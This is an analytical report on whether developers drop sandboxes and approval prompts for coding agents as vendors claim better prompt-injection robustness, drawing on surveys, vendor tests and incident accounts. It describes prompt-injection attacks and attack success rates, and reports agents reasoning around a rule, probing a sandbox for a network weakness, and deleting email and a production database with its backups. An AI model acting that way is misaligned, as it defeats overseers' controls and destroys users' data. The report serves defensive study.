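Claude Code users give the agent more freedom as they gain experience. New users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* puts the figure above 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Interruptions also rise, from 5% to about 9% of turns, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent. Anthropic takes this to mean that experienced users supervise differently, by watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong.

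Watching an agent works better against slow failures than fast ones. A person can stop an agent that is slowly rewriting the wrong part of a program, but a hijacked agent can send out a cloud key with one command before anyone has read it. People also interrupt mostly for reasons unrelated to security. According to The Decoder, 32% of interruptions supplied missing context or corrections, 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and none of the other common reasons it lists is a suspected attack.

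Other logs also show that users stay involved. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, found that users interrupted or corrected Claude Code on about half of their prompts, even when the agent wrote all the code. Most of these were corrections made after the agent had finished its turn, when users could still fix bad code but could not prevent a leak during that turn.

Part of the rise in automatic approval may come from who keeps using the tool. People who worry about agents may stop using it early, leaving experienced users who were relaxed about agents from the start.

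### No jump when a new model arrives

Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of Claude Code turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. Anthropic found that the increase was smooth across model releases, and the period includes the launch of Opus 4.5, when Anthropic published its browser test results. If announcements about better models led developers to relax, their behavior should have changed noticeably after each release, so the increase looks more like a growing habit than a response to new claims.

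The evidence is weak, however, because a turn's length doesn't show which defenses surround the agent. Developers might also take weeks to hear about a model's robustness or believe it. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds, so the trend is limited to a very small group of sessions. Even the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, when many new users were joining.

Anthropic's own staff may have come to trust Claude Code more as it improved. From August to December 2025, its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, and the average number of times they intervened in a session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. They may have been just as careful as before, since an agent that makes fewer mistakes needs less correction. If they did become more trusting, it was probably because the agent was good at its job, just as drivers come to trust partial automation that works well.

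### What developers report

Surveys can ask about trust, which logs can only hint at. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 people who use AI agents in software work and then surveyed 115 others. The 107 who answered questions about permissions chose which conditions made them more likely to grant a request:

| Condition | Share more likely to grant permission |
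|---|---|
| The agent works in a controlled or isolated environment | 82.2% |
| The access has clear limits | 81.3% |
| They trust the tool or vendor, from experience or reputation | 57.0% |
| Safeguards constrain risky actions | 55.1% |

The 57% is the most direct survey evidence that developers loosen control when they trust a tool. But the question combined experience and reputation, so the answers don't distinguish respondents who believed a vendor's announcement from those who had used the tool for a year without trouble. Granting a request is also a smaller step than removing a sandbox.

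More people said that an isolated environment made them willing to grant permission than said that trust did. Outer defenses therefore also lead developers to review requests less carefully. This is mostly sensible, because a sandbox limits the damage a bad approval can do. It becomes dangerous if a developer upgrades the model, removes the sandbox, and still relies on approval prompts that nobody has read carefully for months.

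About a third of respondents said they had become less careful with permission requests over time, and 31.8% said they watched less closely after the agent had performed reliably. One interviewee described getting used to similar requests until "I stopped caring". Another became more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents. Still, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data.

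Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how they had worked with coding agents in a recent month. Although 63% required approval or a warning before risky actions, 64% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, and 21% did so when the agent wanted to read passwords and other sensitive files. Among developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, so careful code review doesn't ensure that a developer also checks the agent's actions.

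Developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to scrutinize the agents' actions less. Wu and colleagues compared autonomy in 11 kinds of work with approval habits for seven kinds of action, and found a significant link in 48 of the 77 pairs. Across another 110 pairs, they found no link between autonomy and safeguards such as restricting the agent's access.

Wu and colleagues conclude that developers who delegated more did not compensate with additional safeguards. If trust led developers to remove safeguards, those who delegated more should have had fewer, but the result shows no sign of this. The survey could easily have missed a modest difference, given its size and the number of comparisons, though it did find clear evidence of less careful approval.

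Developers who knew about the dangers weren't more careful either. Among those aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This doesn't show that learning about attacks makes developers careless, though. The unaware group had only 46 respondents, and the "incidents" included problems such as passwords written into generated code, which may not make anyone think about a hijacked agent.

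Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to grant an agent more autonomy. In 66% of the answers, developers mentioned reliability, by which they mainly meant getting the work right. In about a third, they asked for firmer limits on the agent, and in 19%, for ways to contain or undo its mistakes, including sandboxes. A vendor that gives developers a more competent model and a good sandbox may get them to delegate more even if it says nothing about prompt injection.

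### Guidance and products that count on robustness

Some written guidance makes outer defenses depend on the model. OpenClaw is an agent that people run on their own computers and can connect to their email and chat accounts. Its *Prompt injection* guidance calls the strong models it recommends "a meaningful mitigation in their own right". Sandboxing is optional, but for smaller models the guidance is to sandbox every session and turn off web access unless users tightly control what the agent reads.

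OpenClaw supports this with a contest of 272,000 attacks, in which attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 1.3% of the time against the smaller Haiku 4.5. By the break-even rule, Haiku in a sandbox would be safer than Opus without one if the sandbox stopped more than about 62% of the attacks that got past Haiku. A user who skips the sandbox because they chose the stronger model could easily end up worse protected. The contest counted an attack as successful only if the agent both carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user, so more attacks may have got past each model than these rates show.

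OpenClaw also warns that adaptive attackers have beaten leading defenses more than 80% of the time, and it recommends a sandbox for sensitive work whichever model the user picks. Its guidance shows that a claim about robustness can reach the instructions developers follow, but not how many developers read the sentence about strong models and ignored the warnings after it.

Anthropic relied on robustness in a similar way when it released Claude in Chrome, its browser agent, to all paying customers in August 2026. The agent had previously needed approval for every action. Now a classifier checks each action and allows those it classifies as safe. Anthropic said it was confident in this change because the model resisted more attacks, the probes covered more types of attack, and the classifier compared each action with what the user had asked for. Users can switch back to manual approval in the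 settings.

This is the best-documented case in which greater robustness helped lead to the removal of a human check. But the vendor made the decision, and it replaced the check with a new defense. The change probably lowered the risk from each attack. On Anthropic's harder browser test, 16.7% of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards of November 2025, compared with at most 0.3% against any of the newer protected models. The old approval prompts would have had to stop more than 98% of the attacks that reached them for the change to raise that risk. The total number of successful attacks could still rise, because many more people now have the agent and can leave it working alone.

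### Can a classifier replace the person?

Anthropic tested this kind of replacement in Claude Code. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, the researchers changed the text of one approval prompt to show a clearly dangerous command, though approving it never ran anything harmful. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

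Anthropic's counts also show how often the two failed together:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Keeping both checks would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers were a poor backup because they refused only 5% of the commands the classifier missed, compared with about 15% of those it blocked.

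Anthropic had an interest in the result, which it used to justify making auto mode the default. The testers had little reason to be careful because they worked in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose. A bank's engineer who sees an agent about to delete the customer database would presumably check the command more carefully. Anthropic also didn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused, a number that would help show whether they were reading the prompts.

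People can do much better when they expect an attack. The programmer Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analyzed over 40,000 plays of a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. The average player caught about 66% of the threats. But the game had warned them about threats, and about a third of the commands were dangerous. A working developer may not see a dangerous command for months.

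Even these players approved one disguised command 65% of the time, although the log above the prompt showed that it would send data to an outside address. Only about a fifth of players caught every threat while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. Many refused routine cleanup, such as deleting old build files. A developer who stayed this suspicious all day would get much less done with the agent.

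Anthropic also found a difference in real use. Among sessions its safety system had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. An AI model graded the harm, and the sample excluded sessions that the safety system hadn't flagged.

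The evidence justifies using a good classifier in place of prompts that people barely read, but not removing a sandbox, because Anthropic never compared the classifier with one.

### Fatigue, deadlines and defaults

The testers in Anthropic's study became less careful during a single session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A change in the vendor's claims about the model is unlikely to explain a drop within one session. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, though a long run of harmless requests could also have made the testers trust the agent more.

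Real users also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission prompts. If they approved prompts simply because they trusted the model, they should approve plans about as often. The comparison isn't clean, because plans are more interesting to read and users may reject them over matters of taste. But it does suggest that users who approve prompts have not stopped judging the agent's work altogether.

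OpenAI also blames friction. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes frustrated users of Codex, the company's coding agent, who switch to Full Access and so lose the sandbox. Others write overly broad permission rules. A "sizable minority" of users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with `python`, and one had permanently allowed a command that starts another Codex agent with its restrictions off.

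Trębacz and colleagues kept the sandbox but replaced the person who approves actions at its boundary with a second AI agent. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720, and only three of the seven rejections ended in a question to the user. This should bring some users back to the sandbox if they were leaving mainly to escape approval prompts, but it would make little difference if they were leaving because they trusted the model.

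The makers of Cursor, another coding tool, give the same reason for automating approvals. Gomes and McPeak argue in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts. The agreement among three vendors is some evidence, but each was also introducing a product that asks users for fewer approvals, and fatigue is a convenient explanation for a company that wants its agents to work longer without stopping.

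Deadlines can have the same effect as fatigue. One of the people Salerno and colleagues interviewed described having three hours to deliver something and deciding, "I'm not going to read anything". This person also said that trusting a tool doesn't mean it does what it claims. A developer like this might skip the checks even if the model were easy to fool.

Often the developer never makes a choice about outer defenses. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) compared five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found no way to set permissions for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode. In Claude Cowork, an old session kept the permissions its user had granted, so someone who reopened it could give the agent access they had forgotten about. Claude Code's sandbox is off unless the developer turns it on.

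Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans have started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator has chosen another mode. In October, the company announced that it would extend this default to most Claude apps. A fall in manual approvals after these dates is therefore very weak evidence of what developers believe. The change also makes Anthropic's judgment more important, because its confidence in its tests now changes the settings of everyone who keeps the default.

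Fatigue and trust may also work together. A developer who is tired of prompts may want an excuse to turn them off, and a vendor's announcement that its new model is very hard to hijack provides a good one. If so, the announcement would have little effect on a developer whose defenses caused no trouble.

### Accidents that followed trust

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said he dropped a defense because he trusted an agent. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman admits he broke his own AI security rule*, he had decided not to give Codex full access to his computer, but changed his mind after two hours because "the agent seems to really do reasonable things". He reported no harm, though he worried that everyone would be tempted into the same habit because failures are rare. Two hours of reasonable behavior is some evidence that an agent is competent, but almost no evidence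 of how it will respond to a hidden instruction.

*AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, tested an OpenClaw agent on a test inbox for weeks before connecting it to her real one. The agent then lost the instruction to ask before acting and began deleting email, and Yue had to run to the computer to stop it. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her explanation: "Got overconfident because this workflow had been working on my toy inbox".

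Yue came to trust the model through experience, and because of that trust gave up the protection of a separate inbox. The instruction to ask first depended on the model remembering it, so it was never an outer defense. An approval prompt enforced by the software would have held the deletions until Yue allowed them.

Alexey Grigorev, who runs online courses in data engineering, lost more. In February 2026, he used Claude Code to move a website to Amazon's cloud. Claude advised him to keep the new site separate from the system that ran his courses, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He also let the agent run Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud systems from a written description. Fortune (2026) traces the accident to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, which caused the software to misidentify what was safe to delete.

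The agent then deleted the whole course platform, including a database with two and a half years of students' work and its automatic backups. Amazon recovered the data a day later. Grigorev wrote in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* that he had "removed the last safety layer" by delegating these commands. Afterwards he stopped agents from running any such commands, turned on deletion protection and made separate backups.

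Grigorev blames his trust in Claude for both the defense he dropped and the damage that followed. But he had relied on Claude to do the work correctly, and had overruled it when it gave good advice. None of these three accounts mentions an attacker, or a vendor's claim that the model could resist one.

No public incident report seems to describe a developer who removed a defense because they believed a robustness claim and was then attacked. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen. Victims may never learn that an agent leaked their data, and a firm that does find out has little reason to publish why it chose its settings. Even a thorough investigation might show that the sandbox was off but not why.

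### The missing experiment

Researchers could test this directly by giving developers the same model and varying only what they read about its robustness. They could ask working developers to set up a coding agent for a project that contains imitation cloud keys and customer records. Each developer would be randomly assigned to read a reassuring test result, a worrying one, or nothing about prompt injection. Both results could be real, because Anthropic has published attack success rates of 2.0% and 90.93% for Opus 5 under different attacks.

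The researchers would record whether each developer kept the sandbox, which files and websites the agent could reach, which actions needed approval, and whether there was a log. They would check again after a few weeks, since drivers using partial automation also took weeks to become less attentive. Half of the participants should start with the sandbox on and half with it off, to distinguish developers who remove a defense from those who never get around to turning it on.

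To separate trust from fatigue, the researchers could also vary how often the agent interrupts developers with prompts. If reassuring claims lead developers to drop the sandbox even when prompts are rare, fatigue isn't the whole explanation. If the claims have an effect only when prompts are frequent, developers may be using trust as an excuse to escape the prompts. Asking developers how likely they think an attack is to succeed would show whether they believed the claims.

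Unlike Anthropic's testers, participants would need something to lose, such as a bonus they would forfeit if a planted attack stole the keys. A vendor could run a more realistic version by randomly varying the wording of its release notices and tracking which settings users change. Anthropic already counts allow-rules and sessions without prompts, so it would mainly need to start counting sandbox use too.

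If 50% of developers kept a sandbox after a worrying result and 40% kept one after a reassuring result, the experiment would need about 390 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is fewer people in total than Anthropic hired for its approval study.

A clear effect on behavior could still be a small effect on risk. Take the earlier example in which the sandbox stops 90% of the attacks that get past the model, and an upgrade cuts the share that get past from 5.5% to 2.0%. If half of developers have a sandbox before the upgrade, an attack succeeds about 3.03% of the time on average. Afterwards, the result depends on how many keep it:

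| Developers with a sandbox after the upgrade | Average chance that an attack succeeds | Offset |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.10% | 0% |
| 40% | 1.28% | 9% |
| None | 2.00% | 47% |

Even if everyone dropped the sandbox, the average risk would be lower than before, because half of the developers never had one. With these numbers, the upgrade could raise the average risk only if more than about 71% of developers had started with a sandbox. But even if the average fell, each developer who dropped a sandbox would face a higher risk than before.

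## What keeps outer defenses in place

To keep useful defenses in place, vendors can describe a model's robustness more carefully, product designers can make a defense harder to switch off, firms can test what a defense does before dropping it, and lawmakers can change who pays for the damage. Hardly anyone has tested these measures on people who run AI agents. Much of the evidence comes from web browsers, pension plans and the vendors' own products.

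### Claims that keep their conditions

The Decoder's headline about Opus 5 didn't mention that the 0% result in the browser depended on auto mode. A vendor can make such omissions less likely by putting the conditions in the same sentence as the figure. It could write, for example, "In Claude Cowork's browser, professional attackers with ten attempts at each of 129 scenarios succeeded 3.70% of the time against Opus 5 alone, and never with auto mode on."

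Each test condition can greatly change the measured attack success rate. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.1, human attackers succeeded in 13% of scenarios, while the company's automated attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded in 84%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when attackers typed instructions into the chat, but failed more often when the instructions came through tools and outside content, which is how most agents receive them.

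Extended reasoning can make a model easier or harder to attack, depending on the task. In Anthropic's July tests of Opus 4.8 without safeguards, it cut the attack success rate from 17.44% to 7.03% in coding but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser. A developer who turned reasoning on because of the coding result would have made a browser agent much easier to hijack.

Vendors differ in how much they publish about robustness. VentureBeat compared Anthropic's report on Opus 4.8, which covered four product surfaces (the settings in which people use the model) and an adaptive attacker, with OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5, which covered one surface and attacks OpenAI already knew about. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a robustness score of 0.963, down from 0.998 for an earlier model. If the score is the share of attacks the model resisted, the failure rate rose from 0.2% to 3.7%, or about 18 times the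 earlier rate. A developer making that upgrade would need stronger outer defenses to maintain the same overall protection.

Fuller reporting puts a vendor at a disadvantage. Anthropic published a 90.93% success rate for an unusually strong attacker, while a competitor that never ran such a test has no such result to explain. Shared tests, such as the benchmark that Gray Swan built with government institutes, reduce this disadvantage. But they become less useful as models improve, and Anthropic warns that a fixed set of known attacks can give "a false sense of security".

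### Do developers heed warnings?

Vendors already publish caveats with their results. In November 2025 Anthropic said it was sharing its browser figures to show progress and did not claim to have solved prompt injection. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, wrote that prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". Both caveats are true, but they don't specify which defenses a developer should keep.

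Other caveats are more useful. When Anthropic made auto mode the default, it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. *Choose a permission mode*, a page in Anthropic's Claude Code manual, recommends limiting the mode that skips all checks to "Isolated containers and VMs" (a VM, or virtual machine, is a simulated computer with its own operating system).

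Willison (2026) advised against deploying any system in which a prompt injection could do irreversible damage, even after people had failed 6,000 times to make an agent running Opus 4.6 reveal a secret. By the 3/n rule, 6,000 independent failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 0.05%, or one attack in 2,000, and a more skilled attacker might do better.

Whether developers follow such advice is unclear. The best evidence on security warnings comes from browsers. In 2013, Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt published a study of more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and about a quarter of Chrome's, but they clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about a site's security certificate, which are often false alarms. People can evidently heed a warning that is rare, specific and interrupts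 what they are doing.

A caveat in a vendor's report appears weeks before a developer opens the settings and doesn't address that developer's files, so it is none of these. The evidence from agents isn't encouraging either. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that the command line labels dangerous. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who knew of incidents approved actions less carefully than those who didn't.

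A better warning would appear when the developer switches off the sandbox and would list the keys and folders the agent could now read. Vendors could easily test the warning by showing it to a random half of users. If it appeared every day, it would probably stop working, as approval prompts have.

### Isolation that nobody has to switch on

If a sandbox is on by default, even a developer who never thinks about security has one. Research on other choices suggests that defaults strongly affect what people do. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea reported in 2001 that participation in one American company's pension plan rose from 49% to 86% of new employees when the company began enrolling them automatically, although they could opt out. In 2019 Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 studies of defaults and found a substantial average effect, though it varied widely between studies.

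Unlike a pension plan, which an employee hardly notices from day to day, a sandbox that stops Docker from working gets a developer's attention within minutes. A default sandbox will therefore last only if it is easy to work in. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes how the Claude Code sandbox tries to do this by asking the user only when a command tries to go outside the allowed folders and hosts.

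The resulting 84% fall in prompts means fewer interruptions, which gives developers a reason to keep the sandbox on even if they don't fear an attack. But the figure doesn't show how many developers kept it on or how many attacks it stopped. Anthropic still leaves the sandbox off by default.

Anthropic went further with Claude Code on the web, where each session runs in a sandbox on the company's servers and the user has nothing to configure. The keys to the user's code repository never enter the sandbox, so a hijacked agent can't leak them. When the agent tries to upload code, a proxy outside the sandbox checks the request, for example that the code is going to the right branch, and only then attaches the real key. The drawback is that the work has to move off the developer's own machine.

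Claude Cowork uses isolation by default on the user's own computer. Most of its users can't judge a shell command, so Anthropic put the agent in a virtual machine instead of relying on their approval. Anthropic describes two problems this caused. Cowork didn't work if the virtual machine failed to start, so the company moved the agent out, and now only the code it runs is isolated there. The virtual machine also partly displaced another outer defense, because customers' security software couldn't monitor activity inside it. Administrators can now collect logs afterwards, but these logs don't replace live monitoring.

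Settings can drift away from even good defaults. By default, OpenClaw answers most unknown senders with a pairing code and doesn't process their messages. OpenClaw's *Security* describes a command that checks whether a user's settings have moved away from the recommended ones. With little effort, a firm can use this command to catch defenses that would otherwise lapse unnoticed, provided that it schedules the check rather than relying on someone to remember it.

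### Limits that a tired person can't approve away

A fixed limit, unlike an approval prompt, doesn't depend on anyone's attention. For example, a programmer can't get past Chromium's Rule of 2 by clicking "allow". In Claude Code, the nearest equivalent is a deny rule, which blocks a chosen tool or action. According to Anthropic, deny rules apply in every mode, including the one that skips all other checks. Another mode, intended for automated scripts, refuses anything that would otherwise require approval.

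Two incidents from Anthropic's monitoring of Opus 5 show why limits need to be enforced as well as written down. A near-final version had clear instructions not to fetch websites with shell commands, but it considered the rule, reasoned its way around it and fetched the site anyway. An earlier version tried to search the web from inside a sandbox by exploiting a network weakness, and failed only because the sandbox didn't have that weakness. Nobody had attacked either agent. Anthropic found such attempts in less than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored.

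A classifier lies somewhere between a person and a fixed limit. When Anthropic examined the dangerous actions that auto mode had let through, it found that the classifier had usually detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's history. A fixed rule that blocks overwriting doesn't depend on interpreting what the user meant.

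Fixed limits also block legitimate work. Anthropic designed the auto mode classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to outsiders, so a user with a good reason to do so must leave auto mode or run the command personally. If this happened every day, users would stop using auto mode. Fixed limits therefore suit actions that are rarely needed and very harmful when they go wrong.

For common actions, making mistakes reversible is often easier. Auto mode lets the agent edit files inside a project without a check, because developers can review the changes and undo them with version control. Cowork can let an agent read and write in a folder but not delete anything. Backups serve the same purpose if the agent can't reach them, but in Grigorev's case the agent deleted the automatic backups along with the database. Nobody can undo a leak of customer records, so developers still need to limit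 where the agent can send data that would do lasting harm if it got out.

### How to retire a defense

Some defenses cost more than they are worth, and a firm should be able to drop them without relying on a vendor's announcement. A workable procedure has five steps:

1. List the threats the defense stops, including any that have nothing to do with prompt injection.
2. In the firm's own setup, measure how many dangerous actions the defense stops after the model has failed to.
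3. Apply the break-even rule to each threat separately, and take the size of the damage into account.
4. Remove the defense in stages, starting where an agent can do the least harm and leaving the other layers on.
5. Before starting, write down the result that would bring the defense back, and keep it in working order.

Counting how often a defense blocks something isn't enough for the second step. Anthropic reports that at Gusto, a payroll software company, the auto mode classifier had blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions since mid-May, and it takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But in Anthropic's March test, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. False alarms alone could therefore account for Gusto's figure.

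Suppose a firm's coding agent asks a person for approval before it runs any shell command. The firm wants to switch to a more robust model and drop the approval prompts. In a copy of its normal setup, the firm tests each model on 500 tasks that contain hidden malicious instructions and 500 in which an agent could easily delete something important by mistake. The firm's own developers review the agent's requests without knowing which tasks are tests.

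| Out of 500 invented test tasks | Hidden instructions | Mistaken deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Old model attempts the harmful action | 40 | 20 |
| Reviewers stop it | 6 | 8 |
| Harm with old model and prompts | 34 | 12 |
| Harm with new model and no prompts | 10 | 16 |

The new model is four times as robust against hidden instructions, and the prompts had barely helped against them, so dropping the prompts easily passes the break-even test. But the new model attempts only slightly fewer harmful deletions, and reviewers had been catching 40% of such attempts, so without the prompts harmful deletions rise by a third.

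The total number of harmful actions falls from 46 to 26, so anyone who looked only at the total would miss the problem. If a deletion does the firm ten times as much damage as a hijacking, the damage rises from 154 units to 170.

The firm would do better to turn on deletion protection and store backups where the agent can't reach them than to keep the prompts only for deletions, because its reviewers missed 12 of the 20. If a repeat test shows that only two of the 16 deletions now do lasting damage, the new setup causes 30 units of damage instead of 154, and the firm can remove the prompts.

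The firm then drops the prompts for 5% of its developers, later for a quarter and finally for everyone. A month without incidents at the first stage is weak evidence of safety, because real attacks may be too rare for any to reach so small a group. The firm therefore plants 100 new attacks a week and decides in advance to restore the prompts if five or more succeed in a week. If the true success rate is still 2%, this rule will cause a false alarm about one week in 20. If the rate has climbed back to 6.8%, the level the firm had with the old model and prompts, the rule will detect the rise in about four weeks out of five. The firm should also repeat the full test whenever the vendor changes the model or someone connects the agent to a new system.

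Anthropic followed much of this procedure when it replaced manual approval with auto mode. It compared the two on the same dangerous commands and started with individual and team plans, giving large firms time to review the change. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. This fallback protects a single session, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't specify an overall miss rate at which manual approval would return for everyone.

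After Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response to Apollo Research's attacks, it caught about half of the attacks it had missed before, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. A firm that tests only new attacks after an update won't notice such losses. Auto mode sets aside very broad permission rules, such as one that allows every `python` command, but they apply again when the user switches to another mode. Someone who returns to manual approval because auto mode seems risky may therefore find that the most dangerous commands run without any approval.

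### When safety rules backfire

A firm can follow this procedure honestly and still drop a defense that mainly protects its customers. Lawmakers could require firms to keep such defenses, but a rule aimed only at developers might make the finished product less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how this can happen in a model where a vendor and a developer share the revenue from an AI product.

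The vendor moves first and gives its AI model a level of safety β₀. The developer then raises the safety of the finished product to β₁. In the simplest version, customers pay r for each unit of safety, the vendor receives a share δ of the revenue, and extra safety gets steadily more expensive for both:

vendor's payoff = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

developer's payoff = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Here c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety is for each party. Suppose r is 2, the parties split the revenue equally, and c₀ and c₁ are both 1. Without regulation, each party contributes 0.5 units of safety, so the product has 1.0 units in total.

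Now a regulator requires developers to reach a safety level of at least 0.8. The product's safety falls from 1.0 to 0.8, because the vendor can now contribute nothing and leave the developer to pay for all of the required safety. The vendor gives up some revenue but saves the whole cost of its own safety work, so it comes out slightly ahead.

| Rule | Vendor's contribution | Product's safety | Vendor's payoff | Developer's payoff |
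|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Developer must reach 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Developer must reach 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.19 | 0 |
| Vendor must reach 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Vendor 0.6 and developer 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

A strict rule for developers raises safety, but the vendor takes nearly all the gain. With suitable rules that commit both to more safety work, the product is safer and both earn more than they did without regulation. Without such rules, each does less because it pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only half the revenue from it.

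The numbers in this table are for a fixed revenue split. In the full model, the parties bargain over the split after they learn the rules, and the product's performance matters as well as its safety. Laufer and colleagues find that weak rules for developers can still reduce safety under a wide range of conditions. In their example with one vendor and three developers, a minimum of 1.2 for the developers alone made two of the three products less safe than having no rule. Adding a minimum of 0.8 for the vendor prevented this.

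In this model, the vendor relaxes because the developer must provide protection, which is the reverse of a developer relaxing because the AI model is robust. The same equations also describe how the developer responds to the vendor. Without a rule, the developer adds 0.5 to the product's safety however safe the vendor's AI model is. Under a binding minimum of 1.2 for the finished product, the developer adds only what is missing. If the vendor improves its AI model from 0.6 to 0.65, the developer cuts its own contribution from 0.6 to 0.55, and the product is no safer. A rule that sets only a minimum for the finished product can therefore lead the developer to offset the vendor's improvement completely.

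Regulators could avoid this by requiring particular defenses, such as a limit on network access for any agent that reads strangers' text and holds customer data. But developers would then have to keep those defenses even after better ones appeared.

The model also assumes that a unit of built-in safety is worth exactly as much as a unit added by the developer, and that regulators can measure both. Neither assumption holds for prompt injection, because a sandbox and a robust AI model stop different attacks, and an AI model's measured robustness depends heavily on the attacker. The result is a good reason to ask how vendors would respond to a rule for developers, but regulators can't use it to decide what level to set.

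### Duties between vendors and developers

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) compares three ways for governments to deal with firms that modify other companies' AI models: regulate these firms directly, require vendors to limit the risks from modification, or rely on voluntary guidance and clearer liability law.

Direct rules for developers would reach the people who make the risky choices, but developers are numerous, from individuals to large corporations, and the burden would fall hardest on small firms. Developers may also know too little about the underlying model to judge its risks. Vendors have more money and information, but they can't foresee every use, and strict duties might lead them to forbid harmless ones. Williams and colleagues recommend starting with guidance and with duties for vendors, then adding targeted rules for developers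 only where developers can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

Williams and colleagues propose rules that fit agents only partly. They count "scaffolding", or software built around a model, as a modification, so a firm that builds its own agent could fall under such rules. A firm that uses a finished agent and switches off the sandbox probably wouldn't, because the proposals exclude those who use a model without modifying it.

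The EU AI Act puts most of its duties for general-purpose models on vendors. Williams and colleagues explain that Article 53(1)(b) requires vendors to make information and documentation available to firms that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. The documentation has to give these firms a good understanding of what the model can and can't do. This duty has applied to new models since August 2025.

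This is the closest the Act comes to regulating robustness claims. The minimum contents include the model's intended tasks, how it interacts with other software and the technical means needed to integrate it, but not attack success rates, the number of attempts or the safeguards a test assumed. A vendor could publish this information on the grounds that developers can't understand a model's limits without it, but a less forthcoming vendor could leave it out and still meet the minimum.

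Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires vendors of the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, to evaluate those models and protect them with adequate cybersecurity. The cybersecurity duty covers the vendor's model and doesn't require a customer to put an agent in a sandbox. A developer that modifies a model can take on a vendor's duties under the AI Act, but the EU's AI Office expected this to happen to very few. Other EU law may matter more to developers. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security standards for makers of products with digital elements, including AI systems, though its main duties don't apply until December 2027.

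The firm in the earlier example dropped its $60,000 sandbox knowing that its customers would bear most of the damage, and better information won't change a choice like that. Clearer liability would give such a firm a more direct reason to keep its defenses. But customers can recover their losses only if someone traces the theft to the agent, and the agent's log may contain nothing suspicious.

### The cost of another layer

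Developers can reasonably object that this protection slows them down. According to Anthropic, users of auto mode on its business plans complete about 25% more pull requests. Some of that difference may exist because the most productive users adopted it first, and more pull requests don't necessarily mean more useful work. But even a 5% gain would be a lot to give up for prompts that stop one dangerous command in seven. The objection is much weaker against isolation, which reduced interruptions in Claude Code.

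Extra layers can also create the false confidence they are supposed to guard against. A developer who turns on Claude Code's built-in sandbox may not realize that it covers only shell commands. Putting the whole agent in a container covers the rest, but Anthropic warns that the agent can still leak anything it can read if it has network access, and can still damage the code if it can write to the project.

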